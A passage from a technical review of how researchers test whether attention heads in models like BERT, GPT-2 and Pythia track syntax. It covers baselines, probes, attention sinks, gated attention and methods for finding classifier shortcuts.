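These guesses are then ready for comparison with the parse, one relation and one direction at a time. *Kittens* is the direct object of *chase*, and the head gets this link right both from the dependent to its governor and from the governor to its dependent. It gets the subject link between *dogs* and *chase* wrong in both directions. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, call the resulting score dependency accuracy:

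$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{|\{(i,j)\in E : j=\arg\max_m \alpha_{im}\}|}{|E|}$$

$E$ contains every pair of words in the corpus that the chosen relation links, with the attending word $i$ first.

The last step is to compare the head's score with a fixed-offset baseline. For each relation, the baseline always picks the word at the offset from the dependent where the governor most often appears. For direct objects in the Penn Treebank, the best offset is two words back, as in *canceled the flights*, and it is right 40.0 percent of the time. The head's margin over this baseline is the part of its score that a single fixed distance cannot explain.

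Two features of the test affect what a high score means. The test records only which word receives the largest weight, so it can record a word with a weight of 0.04 if nearly all the remaining weight goes to a separator. It also scores a head for direct objects only on words that are direct objects, so a head that follows the nearest-verb rule, and therefore treats subjects and objects alike, could still score well.

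### BERT's 144 heads

Clark and colleagues ran the test on all the heads of BERT-base. The table gives the best head for each of 14 relations, sorted by margin. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the minimum share of the cases the offset rule gets wrong that the head must get right to reach its score. This minimum assumes that the head is right in every case where the rule is right.

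| Relation | Layer-head | Accuracy | Best fixed offset | Margin | Minimum accuracy where the offset fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 (two back) | 46.8 | 78% |
| Determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 (next) | 42.6 | 88% |
| Passive auxiliary | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 (next) | 42.0 | 71% |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 (two back) | 41.7 | 64% |
| Clausal complement | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 (two back) | 36.4 | 42% |
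| Clause marker, such as *because* | 8-2 | 50.7 | 14.5 (two ahead) | 36.2 | 42% |
| Possessive | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 (next) | 32.8 | 63% |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 (next) | 13.0 | 24% |
| Auxiliary | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 (next) | 9.6 | 34% |
| Adverbial modifier | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 (next) | 8.6 | 14% |
| Verb particle, such as *up* in *give up* | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 (previous) | 7.7 | 90% |
| Adjectival modifier | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 (next) | 7.3 | 23% |
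| Preposition | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 (previous) | 4.9 | 13% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 (next) | 0.2 | 1% |

The direct-object result is impressive because the head still finds the verb at least 78 percent of the time when the verb is not exactly two words back. For noun modifiers, the head may only be picking the next word. The margin of 0.2 is also the best result from 288 candidates (144 heads in two directions), and choosing the best of so many can produce a tiny advantage by luck.

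This difference is not visible in the maps. The best head for adjectives is right 75.6 percent of the time and the best head for objects of prepositions 76.3 percent, so someone browsing sentences would see correct links about equally often for both. Yet the first beats its offset rule by 7 points and the second by 42. In *the morning flights*, the map shows the same line from *morning* to *flights* whether the head always attends to the next word or finds the noun a modifier belongs to.

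A head can perform well even if it beats its baseline by a small margin. The best head for verb particles gains only 7.7 points because the baseline leaves just 8.6 to gain, so it must get about nine in ten of the cases the baseline misses right. Subtracting the baseline therefore understates how well heads perform on relations that nearly always span the same distance.

Layer 4, head 10 appears in both halves of the table. It has the best score for passive auxiliaries, auxiliaries, adjectives and noun modifiers, with margins from 42.0 down to 0.2. In all four relations the governor usually follows the dependent, so the head may be attending to the main word of the phrase ahead rather than detecting any one relation.

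For every relation except objects of prepositions, the best results came from heads in which dependents attend to their governors. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because a word has only one governor but may have several dependents. They also found that heads can differ systematically from the annotation. In the possessive relation, head 7-6 picks out *'s*, while the treebank marks the noun before it. They counted *'s* as correct, so part of that head's score depends on that choice.

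They applied the same idea to coreference, in which two expressions refer to the same thing, as a name and a later pronoun do. These links are usually longer than dependency links, so position helps less. One head found a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time. A rule-based system was correct 69 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 27 percent for choosing the nearest mention.

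### The same test on other models

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on BERT-large and on RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more data. Each model has 384 heads. They used a different parsed corpus, ignored the direction of the links, and added a BERT-large with random weights as a second baseline.

| Relation | Untrained BERT | Fixed offset | BERT-large | RoBERTa |
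|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 12.9 | 40.5 | 86.4 | 69.3 |
| Determiner | 12.6 | 56.7 | 96.3 | 74.4 |
| Case marker | 13.7 | 38.7 | 88.8 | 75.6 |
| Subject | 16.8 | 40.4 | 60.7 | 50.2 |
| Adjectival modifier | 11.1 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 79.3 |
| Adverbial modifier | 11.8 | 57.6 | 62.6 | 58.5 |

The pattern closely matches Clark and colleagues' results, with large margins for objects and determiners and small ones for modifiers. Beating the untrained model proves very little, because that model does far worse than the offset rule.

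The result for case markers depends heavily on the annotation scheme. In *flights to Houston*, this corpus makes *to* depend on *Houston*, and heads beat the offset rule by 50 points. The Penn Treebank annotation makes *to* depend on *flights* instead, and there the best head beat the rule by only 5 points. In that scheme, *Houston* depends on *to* through a separate relation, the object of a preposition, and heads again did very well on it. BERT's heads seem to connect prepositions to their nouns much more reliably than to the words that the whole phrase modifies. Someone who looked only at the older scheme's "preposition" relation would have concluded that heads handle prepositions badly.

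RoBERTa's heads score lower than BERT's on all six relations, although RoBERTa is the stronger model. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on grammar in transformers, including results on BLiMP, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The large version of RoBERTa scored highest among the models with complete results. The scores of a model's best heads are therefore a poor measure of how well the model handles grammar.

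Htut and colleagues also tested BERT after further training. Training it to judge whether sentences are acceptable barely changed the scores. Training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another raised the score for adverbial clauses from 26.6 to 34.5 and for clausal subjects from 48.1 to 63.0. The second gain may amount to only four examples, because all the scores for clausal subjects are multiples of 1/27, as they would be if the corpus had only 27 of them.

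### When to call a head syntactic

Almost any head will match some relation some of the time, so researchers need a threshold. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) call a head syntactic if its accuracy on a relation is at least 10 percent higher than the accuracy of always picking the most common relative position for that relation. They tested the 48 encoder heads of models that translate from English on subjects, direct objects, adjectives and adverbs, using an automatic parser to label the sentences.

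In a model that translates news and similar text into Russian, the best head found an object's verb 73 percent of the time, against 41 percent for the baseline. In a model trained on film subtitles, the figures were 84 and 46 percent. Results for adjectives were borderline. The best head found an adjective's noun 82 percent of the time in the first model, against 72 percent for the baseline, and 81 percent of the time in the second, against 80 percent.

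It is unclear from the threshold's wording whether 10 percent means percentage points or a proportion of the baseline. In the subtitle model, the best head found the verb from its adverb 42 percent of the time, against 33 percent for the baseline. This is an improvement of 9 points, or 27 percent of the baseline, so the head passes only if the threshold is proportional. A threshold of 10 points would also exclude BERT's verb-particle head, because no head can beat a baseline of 91.4 percent by that much. Eight of the 14 relations in Clark and colleagues' table would pass the 10-point threshold.

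Scores also depend on the text. The best head for finding the subject from the verb scored 45 in the news model and 77 in the subtitle model. Voita and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the subtitle model needs to attend more to subjects because they vary more. About 91 percent of subjects in the news data are in the third person, against 47 percent in the subtitles, and Russian verbs change form to match the subject.

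The share of heads that counts as syntactic varies widely with the criterion. Limisiewicz and Mareček's survey lists 15 to 19 percent for Voita and colleagues' translation models and 46 percent for BERT in a later study. In another set of translation models, 0 to 8 percent of heads met the criterion of producing, on their own, a whole parse better than a simple baseline.

### From single relations to whole sentences

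No individual head comes close to parsing a sentence. Clark and colleagues' best head over all relations achieved a UAS of 34.5, compared with 26.3 for a right-branching baseline, which always chooses the next word as the governor.

The most-attended-word test may be slightly unfair because its guesses need not form a tree. Two words can each be the other's most-attended word, as *chase* and *kittens* were above, leaving the rest of the sentence unconnected. Htut and colleagues therefore also computed a maximum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the largest total weight that connects all the words without a loop. They gave the method the correct root of each sentence. Some heads still found subjects and objects well, but no head produced trees substantially better than the right-branching baseline, even though that baseline was not given the root. They concluded that BERT has specialist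 heads for some relations but no general parsing head.

Several heads can share one relation. *Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, 2020) identifies one head in BERT-base that links adjectives to nouns up to two words away, and another that does so at longer distances, as in *a stable, green economy*. Direct objects are also split between a short-range and a long-range head. A test that looks for one head per relation will underestimate how well the model's heads capture these two relations.

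To combine such heads, Limisiewicz and colleagues ranked the heads by their accuracy on a relation, started with the best one, and kept adding heads as long as the averaged map became more accurate, up to four. They chose the heads on one set of sentences and tested them on another, so that heads that were accurate only by chance would not inflate the results. Accuracy on the verb-to-subject relation rose from 62.7 to 76.0, compared with an offset baseline of 45.8. Accuracy rose less for relations on which a single head was already accurate, such as determiners, which went from 95.2 to 97.2.

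Some of that success comes from changing the annotation to match BERT. For example, Limisiewicz and colleagues made *is* the root of *cat is an animal*, where the original scheme uses *animal*. Without these changes, the subject score would have been 70.1 instead of 76.0. Linguists disagree about such cases, so the changes are defensible, but adapting the corpus to BERT makes it a less independent standard.

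For whole sentences they kept the original annotation, and again supplied the correct root:

| Method | Heads used | UAS |
|---|---|---|
| Right-branching baseline | none | 35.5 |
| Best single head | 1 | 37.2 |
| One head per relation and direction | 15 | 37.4 |
| Up to four heads per direction, same heads for all relations | 8 | 51.2 |
| Up to four heads per relation and direction | 48 | 52.0 |

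Most of the improvement came from averaging several heads. Matching heads to individual relations added only 0.8 points, and eight heads did almost as well as 48. This fits poorly with the view that each head in BERT specializes in one relation. Limisiewicz and colleagues also found heads in a multilingual BERT that each cover adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners and tend to point to the main word of a phrase, much as layer 4, head 10 seems to do.

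The method also worked much better for some languages than others. In the multilingual model, average accuracy over non-clausal relations was 73.2 for English, against a baseline of 52.8. For Korean it was 32.4, below the baseline of 41.8. Turkish trees were also worse than the baseline. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on too little text in languages that put the verb after the object.

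### What a trained probe adds

Clark and colleagues went further and trained a small parser, or probe, to combine all 144 maps. BERT itself stayed fixed. The probability that word $i$ is the governor of word $j$ is

$$p(i\mid j)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\Big)$$

where $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$. The probe learns $w_k$ and $u_k$, one number per head for each direction, from parsed sentences. A second version lets these numbers depend on the two words, which it represents by GloVe vectors, a fixed list of word vectors from outside BERT. It can then learn to rely on the determiner head when the dependent is *the*.

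| Parser | UAS |
|---|---|
| Right-branching baseline | 26 |
| Maps from a mostly untrained BERT, plus words | 30 |
| Words and the distance between them, no maps | 58 |
| BERT's maps only | 61 |
| BERT's maps, plus words | 77 |

The score of 77 shows that BERT's maps contain a lot of grammatical information. The probe could not have learned to parse from just any set of maps, because it scored only 30 when it used the same word vectors with maps from a BERT that had kept only its trained word and position vectors. The parser that uses only words and distances is a more demanding comparison. Its score of 58 means that it gets more than half the governors right, so much of the 77 could come from knowledge that does not require BERT. The maps alone beat this parser by just 3 points.

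The score doesn't show that any head represents grammar, because the probe learned from correct parses how to use the maps. Suppose one head always attends to the next word and another always attends to the previous one. Neither represents grammar, but a probe can learn that a determiner's governor usually follows it and a particle's governor usually precedes it, and use the matching head for each word. The probe would parse many sentences correctly, but the grammatical rule would be in the probe rather than in the heads.

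A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. In Graichen and colleagues' review, 85 percent of 147 probing studies reported finding grammatical information, with no substantial differences between grammatical phenomena. But models' performance varied considerably between phenomena, and was better on agreement than on negation, for example. If probes succeed equally whether models perform well or badly, their success is weak evidence of what the models do.

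Probes are more informative when researchers score each grammatical relation separately, as Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) did in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. They trained probes on the token vectors of five models, from BERT-base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Average accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Accuracy was also lower for relations whose governors vary more in meaning, largely regardless of distance. Frequency mattered less. For example, the probes recovered adverbial clauses far less often than passive auxiliaries, although the two are about equally common in the corpus.

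Vigneaux and colleagues connect this to Clark and colleagues' finding that dependents usually attend to their governors. A head has to give the dependent a query that matches the governor's key, and this should be harder if the possible governors lie in many different directions. They offer this as a conjecture and did not examine attention maps.

### Models that read left to right

Most of these results come from encoders. In a decoder, each pair of words has only one attention weight, from the later word to the earlier one. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) adapts the test to decoders by choosing, for each word, the other word with the largest attention weight in either direction.

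Choosing the largest weight could favour earlier words. The tenth word in a text divides its attention among about ten words, so each gets 0.1 on average. Later words in a context of 1,024 tokens divide theirs among hundreds, so the tenth word gets only about 0.002 from each. Aoyama and Wilcox tried correcting for this, found similar results and reported the uncorrected scores.

They used the test to follow small GPT-2 models and Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters during training. For each relation they took the best head's result, then averaged these results over all links. In the Pythia models, this score jumped after about 512 million tokens of training, and BLiMP scores began to rise sharply soon afterwards. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) had described a similar jump in BERT-style models and named the pattern syntactic attention structure. Both studies also trained models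 while suppressing the pattern, to test whether it matters.

Aoyama and Wilcox call their score a UAS, but it is not comparable with the figures above. A parser has to find a word's governor without being given the correct relation, while Aoyama and Wilcox use that relation to choose which head to check. They also don't subtract a fixed-offset baseline, so part of the jump could come from heads that learn to attend to neighbouring words.

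In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) dealt with rival explanations by training GPT-2 small from scratch on Wikipedia text in which they had altered function words such as *the*, *of* and *is*. In one version, they kept the positions of the function words but shuffled which word appeared in each. In another, they moved function words away from the edges of phrases.

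With ordinary English, a few heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, gave the most attention to function words across nearly all types of BLiMP sentences. With shuffled or displaced function words, this attention was spread over many heads. The shuffled version has just as many function words in the same places, so position and overall frequency cannot explain why the attention is concentrated in ordinary English. The concentration seems to depend on particular function words going with particular kinds of phrase. BLiMP accuracy was also higher with ordinary English, at 72.7 percent compared with 67.0 percent for the shuffled version.

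Still, a head could give most of its attention to a function word such as *the* without tracking its grammatical relation to the right noun. Yang and colleagues did not score heads against a parse, but they found that deleting function words from the test sentences hurt the ordinary-English model most, which suggests that it relies on them. However, deletion affects every head, so it does not show that the few concentrated heads are responsible.

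Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, examined attention while models learned to generalise a grammatical pattern. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters, similar in design to Meta's LLaMA, and tested them on BLiMP pairs such as *Raymond is selling this sketch* and *Raymond is selling this sketches*. They separated pairs whose key phrase, here *this sketch* or *this sketches*, had appeared word for word in the training text from pairs whose phrase had not. For five grammatical patterns, models reached 80 percent accuracy on the unfamiliar phrases 100 to 900 training steps after reaching it on the familiar ones. This delay did not appear when the pairs were split at random into groups of the same sizes.

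Muckatira and colleagues then measured attention from the word that decides whether the sentence is grammatical to the earlier word it must agree with, as from *sketch* to *this*. This attention rose strongly in a few heads between an early point in training and the point where the model had generalised. The largest rise was in an early layer for agreement between determiners and nouns, and in later layers for agreement between subjects and verbs.

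These rises are difficult to interpret without a positional baseline. The two words in *this sketch* are next to each other, as are the subject and verb in the example *Paula references Robert*, so a head learning to attend to the previous word would show the same rise. The differences between patterns count against a single previous-word head as the whole explanation. The random splits don't help rule it out, because they test the delay and not the attention. Sentences with extra words between the subject and the verb would provide a better test.

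### Current large models

Few dependency tests exist for current large models, and no one seems to have published results of the most-attended-word test on one. Aoyama and Wilcox's largest model has 410 million parameters. Vigneaux and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the largest was GPT-J, from 2021, and they used probes on token vectors. In Graichen and colleagues' review, which covers work up to July 2025, BERT and its variants account for 58 percent of the results, and 69 percent of the papers study only English. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) states that researchers have amply shown that large language models contain syntactic heads, but four of the five studies it cites for this date from 2018 or 2019.

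The test would be easy to run on any model with public weights. Until someone runs it, we won't know whether a current chat model has a head that finds direct objects as well as BERT's does.

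## Position, word identity and idle attention as rival explanations

BERT's direct-object head (layer 8, head 10) easily beats the fixed-offset baseline, but a fixed offset is only one alternative to grammar as an explanation for the head's behavior. The head might instead attend to the nearest earlier verb, or connect words that often occur together, such as *cats* and *chase*.

### Six sentences and four rules

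The table shows which word should receive the most attention under each rule. "None" means that the rule predicts no link.

| Sentence | Attending word | Object's verb | Two words back | Nearest earlier verb | Familiar pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs chase the cats | cats | chase | chase | chase | chase |
| The dogs chase the small grey cats | cats | chase | small | chase | chase |
| The dogs chase, whenever they wake, the cats | cats | chase | wake | wake | chase |
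| The dogs chase the birds while the cats sleep | cats | none | while | chase | chase |
| The dogs chase the farmer's cats | farmer | none | chase | chase | none |
| The wugs blicked the small grey daxes | daxes | blicked | small | blicked | none |

The first sentence cannot be used to distinguish between the rules. In the second, the adjectives move the verb out of its usual position. The third has an awkward word order, but it puts another verb between the object and its own verb. In the fourth, *cats* still follows *chase*, but it is now the subject of *sleep*. The fifth puts a distractor noun, *farmer*, where the object usually stands. The sixth uses invented words, so the head cannot have learned the pair from its training text. The endings and word order still mark *blicked* as a verb and *daxes* as its object.

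A head that always attends to the nearest earlier verb passes the second and sixth sentences, so invented words alone would not expose it. A head that handles real objects correctly could also fail because the tokenizer breaks *blicked* and *daxes* into unfamiliar pieces. The fourth and fifth sentences fill a gap in the most-attended-word test, which scores only real direct objects.

Another rival explanation is how informative the words are. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, measured this by how far a word shifts a model's answers to 150 questions, and found that informative words tend to pass information to less informative ones. In *chase the cats*, *cats* might attend to *chase* only because *the* carries so little information. The adjectives in the second sentence help here too, since they give *cats* other informative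 words to attend to.

Cho and colleagues also found that when they put two words side by side, plural nouns changed the model's vector for *are* more than its vector for *is*, and animate nouns changed the vector for *who* more than the one for *which*. These finer preferences look grammatical, but they do not identify a grammatical head, because the researchers measured them by replacing a word's whole vector, to which many heads contribute.

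Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, developed a general test of whether a head's attention follows position or word identity. They swap blocks of text and check whether the attention stays in the same places or moves with the words. A head is positional on a text if its scores depend only on where the other tokens are, and symbolic if they depend only on what those tokens are. A head that is fully both must attend evenly to every token, because its scores can depend on neither position nor identity.

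They applied the test to models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families, using lists of people and their favourite colours. These models encode position by rotating parts of each query and key at different speeds. Symbolic heads relied on the slow rotations and positional heads on faster ones. A head that follows familiar word pairs would also get a high symbolic score, so a high score is not evidence of grammar. A head that tracks direct objects should be partly positional and partly symbolic, because English uses word order to show which noun is the object.

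Comparing the model with an untrained copy shows whether training produced the pattern, but not which of the four rules a head follows, because a head can learn any of them in training. Comparing the candidate head with random heads from the same layer helps to test whether it matters. If switching off the candidate does no more damage than switching off the random heads, there is no reason to single it out.

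### Where attention goes when a head has nothing to do

A head must distribute its attention among the tokens even when a rule predicts no link. In BERT-base, most of this attention seems to go to the separator, the marker that BERT places after each passage. Clark and colleagues found that separators receive more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Most of their texts had 128 tokens, including two separators, which would together receive less than 2 percent of the attention if it were spread evenly.

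Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to the separator is a "no-op", meaning that the head does nothing when its function does not apply. They based this on the direct-object head, where objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also considered whether the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use. In that case it would be expected to attend broadly to the passage, but in the relevant heads it gives more than 90 percent of its attention to itself and the other separator.

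To test this, they computed how sensitive BERT's training loss is to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the loss was barely sensitive to attention on the separator. This supports the no-op reading, but the measure covers only small changes to the weights. Removing the separator altogether would shift its weight to words whose values do have an effect.

Attention sinks like this one can make a map misleading. Suppose *cats* gives 0.90 of its attention to the separator, 0.06 to *chase*, 0.03 to *dogs* and 0.01 to itself. A heat map that includes the separator shows a mostly idle head. If the separator is removed and the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the same head appears to link the object strongly to its verb. Printing the sink's share beside each rescaled row would prevent this misreading.

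### Why sinks form

The usual explanation is that the softmax forces a head to attend to something, and that attending to a token with a value close to zero has little effect on the head's output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, illustrates this by plotting the attention weights, the sizes of the values and the product of the two side by side for a BERT-base head. This is a good way to check a bright stripe, since the stripe fades from the product if the values are small. The survey also describes a feedback loop in which high attention to a sink pushes its value down, and the low value attracts more attention.

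Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue instead, in *What are you sinking?*, that sinks act as fixed reference points that give the model's vectors a stable coordinate system. In their analysis, sinks appear in the earliest stages of training, and the way a model encodes position influences which kind of reference point it develops.

If sinks are mainly off switches, though, heads with another way to switch off should not need them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tested this by adding gates, which scale attention outputs up or down. Sinks disappeared entirely when each head had its own gate that depended on the current token's vector, but remained when the gates were fixed. This favours the off-switch account, because a model with gates would presumably still need a coordinate system. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) also supports it by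 proving that softmax attention needs a sink for certain tasks that depend on whether a trigger is present.

Models can produce sinks in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the components that produce sinks in GPT-2 and notes that, for each component, some models lack it and still have sinks. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that the token vectors reorganise roughly two or three layers before a sink appears, and that editing them at that stage can change whether the sink forms.

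An idle head may show a diagonal instead of a stripe. According to *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026), each token attending to itself can also act as a kind of off switch, and such diagonal patterns are common in trained transformers.

Nor is every stripe idle. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish no-op sinks from broadcast sinks, which send the same information to many tokens. The two look alike in a map but differ in their values. Suppose a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight on the sink and produces an output of length at most $\delta$. If no value is longer than $V_{\max}$, the sink's value $v_s$ must satisfy

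$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

The other tokens contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ in total, too little to cancel a long sink value vector. If the sink receives 95 percent of the weight, the output is no longer than 0.1 and $V_{\max}$ is 1, then the sink's value vector has a length of at most 0.16.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a model that processes images. One group had values less than a fifth of the usual length, while the other had values of ordinary length and gave nearly the same update to every token. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero made little difference to the model's final vectors, but blocking attention to the sink disrupted them. So a sink can matter even though it contributes nothing, because it keeps weight away from other tokens. Their tests on trained models used only vision models, so the balance between the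 two kinds may differ in language models.

### Models without sinks

The best-known design for removing sinks comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's weighted average of the values by a gate:

$$\sigma(x_iW_\theta)\odot\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

Here $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ turns every entry into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate near zero switches the head off for that token, regardless of where the head attends. In their models, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 percent to 4.8 percent, and the share in layer 21 fell from 83 percent to 4 percent. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that gates also weaken the training signal passing through the first token's value, which helps explain why the sink does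 not develop.

This works well only if each head has its own gate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that when Qiu and colleagues shared the gate scores across heads, 30.1 percent of attention stayed on the first token. It also warns that the evidence covers only texts of up to 128,000 tokens and models of up to 15 billion parameters, while the models now in use have different designs and read longer texts.

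OpenAI's gpt-oss instead gives each head a learned sink score, as *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes. The softmax includes this score in its denominator, but the score belongs to no token, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1.

These designs make maps cleaner but not necessarily easier to interpret. In a gated model, a sharp link from *cats* to *chase* contributes almost nothing if the gate is near zero, and the map does not show the gate. When gating removes the stripe, it also removes a visible sign that the head is idle. Gates do not always remove stripes, though. In the vision models that Fesser and colleagues studied, gates eliminated no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks. Adding registers, extra tokens that carry no part of the image, mostly moved the sinks onto the registers.

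### Testing heads with ambiguous words

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, applied several of these controls to Pythia, a family of decoders with published checkpoints from throughout training. They studied how models use context to interpret ambiguous nouns such as *lamb*, which is food in *She liked the marinated lamb* and an animal in *She liked the friendly lamb*. They tested how well the distance between the model's two vectors for *lamb* predicted people's judgments of how related the two meanings were.

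The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, explained 15 percent of the variation in these judgments. The 410-million-parameter model explained 52 percent, close to the best Pythia model's 60 percent. Rivière and Trott then looked for heads whose attention from the noun to the disambiguating word rose during training as the model's performance improved. In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in layer 3 stood out. By the end of training, head 2 gave an average of 0.76 of its attention to the disambiguating word.

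In these sentences, however, the disambiguating word always comes directly before the noun, so both heads could have been attending to whatever word came before. To test this, Rivière and Trott first subtracted each head's average attention to the previous token. Both heads attended more to disambiguating words than to previous tokens in general, but by the end of training the difference remained statistically significant only for head 2.

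They then moved the modifier away from the noun, as in *friendly sort of lamb*. Head 1 still attended to *friendly*, but head 2 switched to *of*. Head 2 therefore depended on position, even though it had passed the subtraction test. Subtracting an average does not rule out a previous-word head that gives some kinds of previous word more weight than others.

The last test changed the disambiguating word to a verb, as in *He swung the bat*, or a noun, as in *The pond was drained*. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads that attended to the verbs were almost entirely different from those that attended to the nouns, and neither group overlapped much with the original two. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that attended to the disambiguating word after both kinds of change, including heads 7 and 14 in layer 1.

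Finally, they disabled the query and key matrices of selected heads by setting them to zero or restoring their values from the start of training. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers. In the 14-million-parameter model, zeroing the two candidate heads lowered performance more than zeroing the comparison heads did, and the gap was about 21 percent of the intact model's performance. In the 410-million-parameter model, zeroing the six most robust heads had an effect about 30 times smaller, with no difference from the comparison heads in the best-performing layer.

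Disabling the heads that behaved most generally therefore had the least effect on the model. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model has other heads that do the same work, which is plausible because it has 16 times as many heads. But they disabled the heads only while testing the original sentences, so the robust heads might matter more when the clue is farther away. They also did not test unambiguous nouns, as in *marinated pork*, so these heads may simply link nouns to their modifiers, whether or not the nouns are ambiguous.

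### Looking for a classifier's shortcuts

A text classifier can also give right answers for the wrong reasons. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied this in models that judge whether one sentence implies another. They suspected three shortcuts:

- The second sentence follows if the first contains all its words.
- The second sentence follows if it appears as an unbroken string in the first.
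- The second sentence follows if it is a complete phrase or clause of the first.

The first shortcut works well on MNLI, the standard training set, where 2,158 examples support it and only 261 contradict it.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates, in which each shortcut is right half the time. They chose nouns that could plausibly fill either role, so that a model could not guess the answer from what usually happens in the world. They trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS. BERT was nearly always right when the shortcuts gave the right answer, but did far worse than chance when they failed. For pairs like *The judge called the lawyer* and *The lawyer called the judge*, it always wrongly predicted that the first sentence implies the second.

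This failure is surprising because BERT's attention distinguishes objects so well. Other tests show that the same version of BERT also handles subject-verb agreement. Evidently, a model can contain grammatical information that a classifier built on it does not use. Accuracy also depends on the training run. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared BERT models with similar scores on the standard test and found that their accuracy on HANS's hardest word-overlap cases ranged from 5 to 55 percent.

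HANS can detect only shortcuts that someone has already thought of. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to use attention to find unknown ones. In BERT classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, they ranked words by how much attention they received from the token used for the prediction. They then looked for words that ranked high in one set of reviews but not in another, on the theory that *good* matters everywhere and *Spielberg* only in film reviews. Finally, they replaced these words with synonyms. When *loaf* replaced *bread* in one kitchen review, the prediction changed from negative to positive, so *bread* was probably a shortcut.

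Human annotators then judged whether each word really determined the sentiment. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 words they considered shortcuts after each step.

| Reviews | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Yelp | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78 | 100 | 100 |

On film reviews, attention alone was almost useless for this purpose, because the words it ranked highest were mostly genuine ones, such as *terrific*. The final results came mostly from the later steps. Replacing attention with a gradient-based method gave similar final results, 34 percent for films and 60 percent for Yelp, so they did not depend on attention maps in particular. The annotators judged only whether a word should matter and could not see whether the model relied on it.

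Planting a shortcut in the training data avoids this problem. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, added actors' names to 0.3 percent of the film reviews used to train a GPT-2 classifier, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. On positive test reviews, inserting the "bad" actor's name lowered accuracy from 84 to 54 percent. To find the heads responsible, they replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a review containing a neutral name. Layer 11, head 2 had the largest effect, and it attended more to the planted name than to random names.

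The map did show the shortcut in this case, but Eshuijs and colleagues already knew which names to look for and had used interventions to find the head. Someone browsing GPT-2's 144 maps without that knowledge could easily have missed the shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues also caution that attention scores alone can be misleading.

Some shortcuts do not depend on any one word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) showed that language models can associate a sequence of parts of speech with a subject area. A model that answers *Where is Paris located?* with *France* may give the same answer to *Quickly sit Paris clouded?*, which is nonsense but has the same sequence of parts of speech.

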